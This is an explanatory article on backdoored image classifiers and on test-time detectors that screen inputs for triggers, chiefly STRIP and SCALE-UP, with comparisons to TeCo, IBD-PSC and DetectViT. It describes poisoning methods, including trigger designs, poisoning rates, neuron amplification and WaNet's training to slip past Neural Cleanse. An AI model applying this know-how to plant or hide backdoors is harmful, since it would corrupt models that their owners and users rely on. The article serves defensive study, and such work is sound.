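# Detecting backdoor trigger images at inference time by checking prediction consistency under corruption

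## Backdoored image classifiers and the task of a test-time detector

An image classifier is a trained model that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "7". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when the picture contains the attacker's trigger, which may be a sticker, a faint overlay or a slight distortion. The model works as its owner expects on clean inputs, which are pictures without the trigger, but returns the attacker's chosen target label on trigger inputs. A test-time detector examines each picture as it reaches the deployed model and tries to determine whether it contains a trigger. One family of detectors does this by altering the picture, running the model again and checking how the prediction changes.

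Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give a small example of the attack in *STRIP*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took 600 of 50,000 training digits, stamped a nine-pixel square (1.15% of the image) in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed the label to 7. They report 44,000 clean digits, which is inconsistent with the 50,000 total, but the poisoned share is a little over 1% either way. The network trained on this mixture classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and labelled 99.86% of stamped digits as 7, whatever the original digit. A network trained without the poisoned digits scored 98.62%, so the backdoored one did slightly better on an ordinary accuracy test.

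### How a backdoor gets in

Training a large network takes data and computing power that many users lack, so they outsource the training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked out what a dishonest supplier could do. In their outsourcing scenario, the user specifies the network, receives trained weights and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level. The supplier can do anything during training as long as the weights fit the specified network and pass that check.

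They also considered a user who downloads a model and retrains its last layers for a new task. They retrained a backdoored classifier of U.S. traffic signs on Swedish signs, and it correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network retrained from a clean U.S. model got 72.7% and 70.2%, which shows that the backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form. An attacker willing to give up some clean accuracy could strengthen the backdoor by amplifying the neurons responsible for it. Amplifying them twentyfold lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

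A few bad images in the training data can plant a backdoor even if the supplier is honest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an insider on the data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Against a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images, around 50 poisoned pictures gave an attack success rate (the share of trigger inputs that receive the target label) above 90%. Five pictures were enough when the attacker only needed the system to misread near-copies of one photograph. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, adds later attacks that edit the weights of a published model or flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it.

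Accuracy tests miss all this for a simple reason. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the attacker's aim as two conditions on a classifier f:

- f(x) = y, for a clean image x whose true label is y
- f(B(x)) = c(y), where B adds the trigger and c picks the label to return

Usually c is constant and gives the target label. In an all-to-all attack, c maps each true class to a different wrong class, for instance y + 1, so the model classifies a 3 stamped with the trigger as a 4. A held-out test set contains only clean images, so it measures accuracy on those images but not how the model responds to the trigger. A larger test set does not help unless it happens to include the trigger.

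Gu and colleagues tested 90 single-target attacks on MNIST, and the backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17% higher than that of a network without a backdoor. On traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made their backdoored model classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The backdoor lowered average accuracy on clean images only from 90.0% to 89.3%. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

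### What a trigger does to the image

The square and the Post-it are patch triggers, which replace a small region and leave the other pixels unchanged. A blended trigger spreads over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues computed each poisoned image as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is a pattern (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise), x is the original image and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can keep α low in the training data, where a person might look, and raise it at the time of attack, because the attack succeeds more often as α increases. Chen and colleagues also did this with an accessory, blending sunglasses into the training images at α = 0.2 and attacking with fully opaque ones. With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

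Many triggers leave traces in an image's high-frequency content, or fine detail, that a defender can look for. *Low-frequency* triggers avoid leaving these traces. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) creates such a trigger by solving an optimisation problem for a smooth pattern that the network learns easily. Blurring a random patch until only smooth variation remains is simpler but works badly. In the paper, models trained with five patterns made this way averaged only 76.29% accuracy on clean images, which an owner would probably notice.

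WaNet warps an image slightly, moving existing pixels short distances without adding new content. Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse grid (4 by 4 in their experiments), interpolate them smoothly over the whole image and apply the same warp to every trigger input. In their inspection test, warped images fooled human judges 38.6% of the time, against 8.7% for patches and 1.4% for blended patterns. The attack success rate stayed near 100% even when they photographed the images off a screen, which greatly reduced image quality.

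Each of these attacks applies the same pattern or warp to every image, whereas a sample-specific trigger differs from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a second network generates a pattern for each image. Training also includes images that carry a pattern made for another image but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore mismatched patterns. A defender who recovers the pattern from one image therefore cannot reuse it on another. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), usually called SSBA, uses steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An encoder network writes a short string into each image as invisible noise, and the model learns to map the string to the target label. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on defence, explains that the noise differs between images even when the string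 is the same because the encoder also takes the image as input.

### Three places to defend

Defenders can work on the training data, on the finished model or on the pictures that arrive once the model is in use.

Filtering the training data means finding and removing the poisoned examples. Activation clustering, for example, compares how a network's hidden layers respond to training images that share a label, since the network assigns that label to poisoned images for a different reason than to clean ones. Filtering helps owners who train their own models but not those who buy them, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an attacker is very unlikely to supply the poisoned data with the model.

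Diagnosing the model means looking for signs of a backdoor before deployment. Neural Cleanse, which Nguyen and Tran credit as the first method able to detect backdoored models, searches for the smallest patch that pushes images towards each label in turn, and treats an abnormally small patch as evidence of a backdoor. Its running time grows with the number of labels, and it becomes less effective as triggers get larger. Nguyen and Tran report that their backdoored models, whose trigger warps the image instead of adding a patch, pass the check.

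Screening inputs at inference time leaves the model unchanged and judges each picture separately. It is the only defence that can stop a particular attack as it happens, because the others don't judge individual pictures. It doesn't need a view of the model's inner neurons, though neither does Neural Cleanse. With screening, an owner can keep using a doubtful model and refuse suspicious inputs. Screening also yields examples of the trigger, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest passing on to the other defences in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They call screening "the last line of defense" for users of a rented cloud model, who cannot see its data or weights.

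Screening requires extra runs of the model for every picture, and Abbasi and colleagues list delay and false alarms as drawbacks of this whole class of defence. It also leaves the backdoor in the model, so a trigger input that the detector misses does its full damage. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking the model's origin and the hardware to guard against tampered weights or flipped bits, in addition to any input defences.

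### Why altering the picture gives the trigger away

Consistency checks rely on the principle that a prediction driven by a trigger responds to changes in the image differently from one driven by the image's content. Gao and colleagues illustrate this by overlaying a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn on a handwritten 8. The backdoored model's predictions varied with the overlay, but when the trigger square was stamped on the 8, the model predicted 7 every time. Their detector, STRIP, scores a picture by how random the predictions are across many such overlays. Low randomness suggests that the picture contains a trigger.

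A trigger image's label can also change more easily than a clean image's, because some alterations destroy the trigger but leave the object recognisable. Liu and colleagues found that, in the same backdoored models, the attack survived some kinds of image corruption and failed under others, while accuracy on clean images declined at a similar rate under most of them. Their detector, TeCo, scores this unevenness across corruptions. Whether a stable or an unstable prediction is suspicious therefore depends on the alteration and the trigger.

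The definition of a backdoor does not guarantee the principle. The two conditions above cover only x and B(x), not altered versions of either, so the regularity comes from how networks happen to learn under the usual training. Attackers who control the training can add further conditions, as WaNet does. Nguyen and Tran found that models trained the usual way relied on pixel-level artifacts, so they added training images with other, random warps under their correct labels to make the model respond to one warp only.

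### A standard set of corruptions

TeCo takes its alterations from a collection built for another purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know how well classifiers cope with the image damage that cameras, weather and file formats cause. They chose 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian (as in low light), shot (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse (as from bit errors)
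- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. The original set applies them to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and versions exist for smaller benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

Severity levels are not directly comparable across corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, and they rescale the error for each type by the error of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging. This unevenness affects any detector that compares the severity at which different corruptions change a label. The corruption set also represents average conditions, not the worst case an adversary could construct.

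Their companion benchmark measures how often small changes to an image alter the model's prediction, without using the true label. This is closer to a detector's task, because a detector has no true label for an incoming image and can only compare the model's predictions with each other.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector screens 1,100 pictures, of which 100 carry a trigger. The counts are invented for illustration.

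| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of trigger inputs that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Papers use different names for these rates. Gao and colleagues, for example, call the false alarm rate the "false rejection rate" and report a "false acceptance rate", which is the share of trigger inputs that the detector misses, or one minus the detection rate.

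The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector starts to flag inputs. AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen trigger input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that clean inputs tend to get the more suspicious scores. Because AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use, two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

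F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged images that carry a trigger. In the example, precision is 90 of 140, or 64%, and F1 is 0.75. With 1,000 trigger images instead of 100 and the same detection and false-positive rates, F1 would rise to 0.92, although the detector would be no better. An F1 score should therefore be reported with the mix of clean and trigger images in the test set. Liu and colleagues also report the best F1 over all possible thresholds, but finding that threshold requires labelled trigger images, which someone deploying a detector normally does not have.

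Some missed detections are harmless because an image can carry the trigger without activating the backdoor. Gao and colleagues examined the trigger inputs that STRIP missed and found that most no longer received the target label. These images still count as misses in the detection rate unless the tester removes them first.

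## Choosing a method by access, data and time

The choice of detector depends first on the defender's access to the model. Some services return only a hard label, which is the predicted class without a score. Others also return confidence scores, a probability for each class. Someone who has the model file can also read its weights and the values its layers compute. The choice then depends on whether clean images are available, how many extra model runs per image are practical, and what kind of trigger the defender expects.

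### What each method needs from the model

Researchers call a detector "black-box" if it uses only the model's outputs, whether those are confidence scores or just labels. STRIP, a black-box detector by Gao and colleagues, needs the scores because it computes the randomness of each prediction from the probabilities of all the classes. A service that returns only the top few scores gives an incomplete sum. An owner could instead count how often each label comes up across the overlays, but the paper's error rates are for the version that uses probabilities.

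SCALE-UP and TeCo need only hard labels, so they suit a user who can send images to a rented model but can see only the labels it returns. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all the pixel values of an image by several factors and checks how often the label stays the same. TeCo applies the standard corruptions at rising severity and records when the label changes.

Other detectors use the model's internals and leave the image unchanged. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes several copies of the model with some parameters amplified, then checks whether the copies' confidence in the original label stays high. The amplified parameters are in batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network. Many convolutional networks have these layers, but standard vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation, so the published method does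 not apply to them.

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and use several attention heads to set how much weight each patch gets. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads these attention weights during a single run and looks for heads that agree too closely or differ too much in how narrowly they focus. The method needs a CLS token, an extra element that gathers information about the whole picture. Huang and colleagues leave transformers without one for future work.

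### Clean images and the expected trigger

STRIP needs clean images for every check because it overlays them on the input. IBD-PSC needs a few to decide how many layers to amplify. DetectViT needs 64 to 128 to set its thresholds, and these can come from a public collection unrelated to the model's task. Huang and colleagues used nature photographs by default and also tried food, pets and flowers. The defender has to assume that such images are clean, since nobody can check them for an unknown trigger.

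SCALE-UP has a data-free version and a "data-limited" one. The data-limited version corrects for classes whose clean images keep their label unusually well when pixel values increase. Guo and colleagues gave it 100 clean images per class, or 1,000 images for a ten-class model and 20,000 for a 200-class model. Average AUROC over six attacks rose only from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. An owner with no clean images loses little detection performance by using the data-free version, at least on these attacks.

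TeCo computes its score without any clean images, though choosing a good threshold without them is a separate problem.

The defender rarely knows what the trigger looks like but may know how images reach the model. An attacker who uploads files controls every pixel and can use faint noise that differs from image to image. An attacker who has to put an object in front of a camera has fewer options, although WaNet's warping trigger still worked when images were photographed off a screen. Gao and colleagues mainly considered the camera case. They limited their threat model to triggers that work on any image, excluding those that work only on certain classes.

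Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues assume nothing about the trigger's appearance, but their methods depend on how the model responds to it. Hou and colleagues object that SCALE-UP can erase a trigger by brightening the image, because pixel values cannot rise above 255 and a white square disappears once its surroundings also turn white.

The table compares the five methods. Its fourth column counts runs beyond the one that produces the ordinary prediction.

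| Method | Access to the model | Clean images | Extra runs per picture | What the trigger must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Confidence scores for all classes | A small held-out set | 100 in most tests; 10 were enough on traffic signs | Work on any image and survive overlays |
| SCALE-UP | Hard label | None, or a few per class | 5 with the paper's example factors | Keep its effect when pixel values increase |
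| TeCo | Hard label | None to compute the score | 15 to 75 | Survive some corruptions better than others |
| IBD-PSC | Weights, including batch-normalisation layers | A few | One for each amplified copy | Hold its label when those layers are amplified |
| DetectViT | Attention weights and a CLS token | 64 to 128, from any source | None | Disturb the balance between attention heads |

### Running time

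Huang and colleagues timed several detectors on one RTX 4090 graphics card, averaging over 100 images for each backdoored model. On their three classification attacks, TeCo took 1.84 to 4.29 seconds per image, SCALE-UP 0.02 to 0.07, and DetectViT 0.012 to 0.016. They did not time STRIP or IBD-PSC. On the smallest of the three models, a card processing one image at a time would screen about 1,400 images an hour with TeCo and about 146,000 with SCALE-UP.

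These figures come from the fastest method's developers, who had no particular reason to optimise the other methods, but the gap is so large that careful programming is unlikely to close it. DetectViT's time also includes the ordinary run of the model, which is needed anyway, so it adds less delay than the figure suggests.

TeCo is slow partly because it may have to run the model on all 75 corrupted versions of an image. It moves on to the next corruption type once the label changes, so the minimum is 15 runs, when every type changes the label at severity 1.

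Making the altered pictures takes time, in addition to running the model on them. Liu and colleagues count the two separately, as up to N × K model runs and up to N × K image corruptions, where N is the highest severity and K is the number of corruption types. Huang and colleagues single out blurring as slow. SCALE-UP only multiplies pixel values, which takes almost no time.

A rough calculation from the published times suggests that TeCo spends at least 0.6 to 3.3 seconds per picture, depending on the model, on corrupting the images and other overhead. DetectViT's time consists mostly of one run of the model, so it gives an upper limit on how long a run takes. TeCo's 76 runs, one for the original picture and 75 for the corrupted ones, should therefore take at most 0.94, 1.02 and 1.24 seconds on the three models, but TeCo took 2.51, 4.29 and 1.84 seconds in total. A faster graphics card would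 shorten only part of the total time, and spreading the corruptions over several processor cores might help more.

Lowering the maximum severity also saves time. If TeCo uses only severity 1, it needs 15 extra runs, one for each corruption. Liu and colleagues varied the maximum from 1 to 5 on five datasets with two types of network. The standard deviation of AUROC across these settings was below 0.02 in eight of the ten combinations and about 0.05 in the other two. They still list the amount of computation as a limitation and hope to find a single corruption that could replace all 15.

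Batching, or running several pictures through the model together, reduces the delay for any method that makes altered copies. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP with batching was about 5% slower than plain inference on CIFAR-10. In Gao and colleagues' test, making ten overlays took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds, which is 1.3 times the 4.63 milliseconds for one ordinary prediction.

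They also suggest choosing the number of overlays without any trigger inputs, by increasing it until the spread of the scores for clean images stops changing much.

SCALE-UP runs the model six times per picture, and batching those runs reduces the delay but not the total computation. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a graphics card has plenty of spare capacity for five more. On a busy server with little spare capacity, the six runs could cut the number of pictures it handles to nearly a sixth. The 5% figure is therefore a fair estimate of the delay on a lightly loaded machine, but it understates the added cost of running a large service.

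### A classifier rented through an API

A company that sends customers' photographs to a rented classifier and gets back only a label for each can use SCALE-UP or TeCo. It cannot use STRIP, which needs confidence scores, or IBD-PSC and DetectViT, which need access to the model.

SCALE-UP needs six calls per photograph, including the original, and TeCo needs 16 to 76. At 10,000 photographs a day, that is 60,000 calls for SCALE-UP and 160,000 to 760,000 for TeCo. If the service charges per call, SCALE-UP multiplies the company's bill by six and TeCo multiplies it by up to 76.

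With TeCo, the company also has to balance speed against the cost of calls. Sending all 75 corrupted copies at once is fastest but includes calls that stopping early would avoid. Sending them one at a time saves calls, but the network delays add up. A compromise is to send all 15 corruption types together at severity 1, then repeat at severity 2 only those that left the label unchanged, and so on. This gives the same score in at most five rounds, with no unnecessary calls.

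SCALE-UP is the sensible starting point when the answer is needed immediately, because it takes less computation than TeCo. TeCo is easier to justify when images can wait, as with uploads that the company checks overnight, or when a wrong label would have serious consequences.

STRIP is an option only if the service returns a score for every class and the company has suitable images to overlay. It needs 11 calls per picture with ten overlays and 101 with a hundred. Ten overlays were enough for Gao and colleagues on one traffic-sign model with one trigger, so the company should repeat their check on its own clean images before relying on ten.

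### A downloaded checkpoint run locally

An owner who downloads a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) can use any of the five methods that fits the network, so the first step is to check the architecture. Running a method takes computing time, but the owner pays no fees.

If the network has batch-normalisation layers, IBD-PSC is an option. The owner makes the amplified copies of the model once, before deployment, then runs each image through the original and all the copies. Hou and colleagues intended the method for owners who have the whole model but lack the computing power to remove a backdoor. Owners with more resources can also try to repair the model.

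For a vision transformer with a CLS token, DetectViT needs the least computation of the five methods. Huang and colleagues say that it adds no delay because the model computes attention weights anyway, but this holds only if the software keeps those weights. Many deployments save memory by using fused attention routines that never store the full table of weights. To use DetectViT, their owners would have to switch to a slower routine, at least for some layers.

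Many downloaded vision models turn a picture into numbers that a language model uses to write a caption or answer a question, so STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo have no fixed list of labels to compare. Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT on LLaVA-1.5, a captioning system of this kind with a backdoored image encoder, and measured 0.023 seconds per picture.

If neither internal method fits, the owner can still use STRIP, SCALE-UP or TeCo, which alter the picture. Choosing is easier than with a rented model because the owner can always get a classifier's confidence scores and can easily run batches. Clean images may still be scarce, which favours SCALE-UP or TeCo over STRIP.

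### Conditions that the comparisons leave out

All three picture-altering methods assume that the defender can query the model freely. A rented service may limit calls per minute, and a classifier in a moving vehicle may have only a fraction of a second before the next frame arrives. Based on its measured times, TeCo would have to become far faster to work in the vehicle. The defender must also trust that the service uses the same model for every copy of a picture, because a dishonest operator could recognise a burst of nearly identical pictures and answer them differently.

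The defender must also be able to alter the picture before it reaches the model. This is easy when pictures arrive as files, but in a sealed device where the camera feeds the classifier directly, there may be nowhere to insert altered copies. Even with files, the service may process the copies again before classifying them. Automatic brightness correction would partly undo SCALE-UP's multiplication, and compressing every upload would add corruption beyond what TeCo applies. The defender can check for such processing by submitting clean pictures with known alterations and seeing whether the labels are as expected.

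Finally, the defender needs some reason to think that the model has a backdoor. If the model is clean, every flag is a false alarm and every extra run is wasted. The difference in consistency between images with and without the trigger may also be missing. When Guo and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of images given to a clean model, its confidence fell whether or not the images contained the trigger.

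Liu and colleagues suggest first checking the model for a backdoor, for example with AEVA, which also needs only hard labels, and using TeCo if the check finds one. This avoids screening every image given to a clean model, where TeCo can raise many false alarms. But if the check misses a backdoor, no images will be screened, so an owner with a lot to lose may prefer to screen them anyway, despite the risk of false alarms.

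## Testing whether a prediction is too stable: STRIP and SCALE-UP

STRIP and SCALE-UP flag an input image when the model's prediction stays the same after changes that would normally alter it. STRIP overlays other images on the input, and SCALE-UP makes the input much brighter.

### How STRIP scores a picture

The defender first sets aside some clean images, which need no labels. For each incoming picture, Gao and colleagues give this procedure:

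1. Draw N images at random from the clean set.
2. Blend each one with the incoming picture by taking a weighted sum of the two, pixel by pixel. This makes N altered copies.
3. Run the model on the copies and collect the class probabilities for each.
4. Compute the entropy of each copy's probabilities and average the N values.
5. Flag the picture if the average is at or below the threshold.

Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. If there are M classes and the model gives them probabilities y₁ to y_M on copy n, the entropy of that copy in bits is

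H_n = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

and the picture's score is the average over the copies:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

The entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability. It is highest when every class gets the same share, at 2 bits for four classes and 3.32 bits for ten.

Suppose a four-class model returns (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) for one copy. The 0.97 contributes 0.043 bits and each 0.01 contributes 0.066, so the entropy is 0.24 bits. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the four contributions are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to 1.85 bits. If every copy of one picture gives the first output and every copy of another gives the second, the pictures score 0.24 and 1.85. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first picture.

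### Confidence within a copy and agreement between copies

The STRIP score is the average of the entropies computed separately for each overlaid copy, so it doesn't compare predictions between copies. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes and illustrate it with labels that change from one overlay to the next.

The score averages the entropy of each copy's prediction, so it doesn't measure whether the copies receive the same label. Suppose the model labels four copies of a picture A, B, C and D, each with probability 0.97. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.24 bits, so the score is 0.24, the same as if all four copies had been labelled A with probability 0.97. The score can also be high when the copies agree. If every copy returns the target label with probabilities (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the score is 1.71 bits and the picture passes as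 clean.

To capture disagreement, a defender could average the probabilities over the copies first and then take the entropy of that average. The four contradictory copies average 0.25 for each class, which gives 2 bits, while the four that agree still give 0.24 bits. In general, the entropy of the average equals STRIP's score plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the predictions for the copies differ. STRIP leaves out this divergence, which is 1.76 bits for the contradictory copies.

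STRIP therefore works only if overlays make the model's predictions on clean pictures uncertain. This is often a fair assumption, because a frog blended with a truck doesn't look much like either. But a classifier can be confidently wrong about a strange image. If the blended copies of a clean picture get confident labels, STRIP will flag the picture as suspicious, even if the labels change from copy to copy.

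The MNIST results show signs of this. Clean digits had an average score of about 0.19 bits, lower than the 0.24 in the example above, so the model was usually confident about the blended digits. Yet the predicted labels varied when Gao and colleagues blended single clean digits with 1,000 others. Much of the evidence on MNIST was probably in these label changes, which the score ignores, and MNIST is also where STRIP made most of its errors. An owner can calculate both quantities from the same N outputs with almost no extra computation, though the published error rates apply only to the original formula.

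### STRIP's tests in 2019

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For each combination of dataset and trigger, they scored 2,000 clean pictures and 2,000 trigger inputs, using 100 overlays per picture. They used only the clean scores to set a threshold with a chosen false alarm rate, then counted how many trigger inputs scored above that threshold.

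| Dataset and trigger | Average clean score, in bits | Missed at 2% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 1.1% | 1.85% |
| MNIST, image-sized heart | 0.189 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.97 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large pattern | 1.11 | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 0.53 | 0% | 0% |

STRIP reports that a false alarm rate of 1% always kept misses below 1%, but the MNIST square trigger is an exception. The claim does hold for the average miss rate over the five tests, which is 0.37%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.5% also produced misses with the heart trigger, at a rate of 1.5%. The tests with no misses are good results, though zero misses among 2,000 trigger inputs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

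The gap between the scores of clean pictures and trigger inputs varied a lot. With the small patch on CIFAR-10, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits and the highest trigger score was below 0.00000001. With a Hello Kitty pattern over the whole image at 70% transparency, the lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest trigger score was 0.0024. STRIP made no errors in either case, but the second gap, about a thousandth of a bit, could easily disappear with another sample of pictures.

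STRIP also detected faint patches and worked when one model had several triggers. When Gao and colleagues made the small patch 50% to 90% transparent and allowed 0.5% false alarms, STRIP missed 0.1% of trigger inputs at 90% transparency and none at the lower levels. They then planted ten triggers in a single model, each with its own target label. At the same false alarm rate, the highest miss rate was 0.1%, for the "airplane" label. When all ten triggers led to the same label, STRIP separated every trigger input from every clean picture.

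These 2019 results come from small networks, none with more than about 310,000 parameters, and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Every trigger was a fixed pattern. STRIP separated clean and triggered images completely on CIFAR-10, which amounts to an AUROC of 1, but later tests of the same kind of attack were less favourable. Using a patch trigger on the same dataset, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.989 for STRIP and Hou and colleagues 0.931, while Liu and colleagues got 0.790 on one network and 0.736 on another. All three groups were proposing rival detectors, so they had little reason to get the best out of STRIP, but they started from its official code. STRIP will probably do worse on a new model than the 2019 error rates suggest, even against a simple patch.

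### How SCALE-UP scores a picture

For the factors by which SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, Guo and colleagues give 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 as an example. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in their notation, and anything above 1 after multiplication becomes 1. If S is the set of factors and C(x) is the label of picture x, the score is

SPC(x) = (number of factors n in S for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of factors in S)

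SPC stands for "scaled prediction consistency". The data-free version flags the picture if SPC(x) is above a threshold T.

Suppose a defender makes ten copies of each picture, with the factors 2 to 11. The model labels a clean photograph "dog" and keeps that label only at factors 2, 3 and 4. Three of the ten copies match, so the score is 0.3. The model labels a second photograph "horse", the attacker's target, and keeps that label at every factor except 11, so the score is 0.9. With T at 0.5, SCALE-UP flags the second photograph and passes the first.

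Unlike STRIP, this score depends only on whether the label changes, not on the model's confidence. A copy labeled "horse" with confidence 0.35 counts as much as one labeled "horse" with confidence 0.99. The score also compares each copy only with the original picture, so the clean photograph would still score 0.3 if the seven copies that lost the label "dog" had all been labeled "cat".

Because the score counts labels, five factors allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The strictest useful threshold flags only pictures that keep their label on all five copies. If 8% of clean pictures do so, the defender cannot get the false alarm rate below 8% without switching the detector off. More factors give finer steps but need more runs of the model. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, detection improved as they extended the range of factors and levelled off at around 11 for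 most attacks.

The data-limited version corrects for classes whose clean images tend to keep their predicted label when brightened. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score over clean images of each class, then adjusts an incoming picture's score using the values for its predicted class. The printed rule is SPC(x) − μ/σ, whereas scores are usually standardised as (SPC(x) − μ)/σ. The two rules can rank pictures differently. For a picture that scores 1 in a class with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, the printed rule gives −2 and the usual one gives 2. Guo and colleagues add that they automatically balance the two terms in their rule to bring them to a similar size. Anyone implementing this version should follow their released code and not the formula alone.

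### Why a trigger's label should survive brightening

SCALE-UP came from an earlier finding that a trigger works as well or better when its pixel values increase. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so Guo and colleagues tried increasing all the pixel values. They trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two kinds of trigger, a 4-by-4 square of random pixels and the invisible image-specific noise of SSBA. As they multiplied the pixel values by larger factors, the models' confidence in the label they had first predicted fell for clean pictures but stayed fairly stable for trigger inputs.

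They also offer a proof for a simplified model. It replaces the network with kernel regression, which classifies an image by a weighted vote of the training images. The weight of training image x_i in the vote on image x is

K(x, x_i) = exp(−2γ‖x − x_i‖²)

where γ is a positive constant, so images that are far from x count for little. The probability of the target label is the share of the total vote that comes from poisoned images and from clean images of the target class.

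Now suppose the training set has as many poisoned images as clean ones. Brightening a trigger input moves it away from all of them, but in the region of the trigger it stays closer to the poisoned images, because only they contain the trigger. The poisoned images then supply at least half of the vote, and the model returns the target label at every brightening factor.

Real attacks are far from these conditions. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, poisoned images made up 5% to 10% of the training data, not half. The proof also leaves out the cap on pixel values. A pixel at 0.5 multiplied by 11 becomes 5.5 in the proof but 1 in the detector, and most pixels in the copy reach the cap. The theorem shows one way stable labels could arise, but it doesn't establish that they will in a trained network.

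The experimental evidence is stronger. When only 0.4% of the training images contained a patch trigger, fewer than 70% of trigger inputs received the target label. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 on the inputs that received that label, and above 0.8 on all trigger inputs, including those that failed to activate the backdoor. Guo and colleagues still warn that detection may get sharply worse when the attack success rate is low, because the method needs a model that has overfitted to the trigger.

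### SCALE-UP's results

Guo and colleagues compared SCALE-UP with STRIP and three other detectors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They poisoned enough training images for the attacks to succeed about 98% of the time, then tested on ordinary images and on copies with a little random noise added. The table gives AUROC for STRIP and for the data-free version of SCALE-UP.

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
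|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.904 |
| Patch with varying place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| Faint full-image perturbation | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.501 | 0.943 |
| Image-specific noise (SSBA) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 |

STRIP was slightly better in five of the six comparisons on patch triggers. SCALE-UP's advantage comes entirely from the other triggers, including WaNet and SSBA, where it still works as a detector while STRIP performs at about chance level.

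SCALE-UP's performance depends on using multiplication. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with random noise of increasing strength, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.928 to 0.724, and the modified detector did no better than chance on WaNet and SSBA. Performance also varies with the network. On Tiny ImageNet, switching from a ResNet to VGG-19, an older convolutional design, lowered the average AUROC from 0.905 to 0.868 and the AUROC on SSBA from 0.948 to 0.767.

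Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suspect that a model fits the clean images of a simple dataset so closely that it also gives them the same labels when they are brightened. STRIP did well on both datasets in 2019, so it may be the better choice for a traffic-sign classifier that returns probabilities, at least against a patch trigger.

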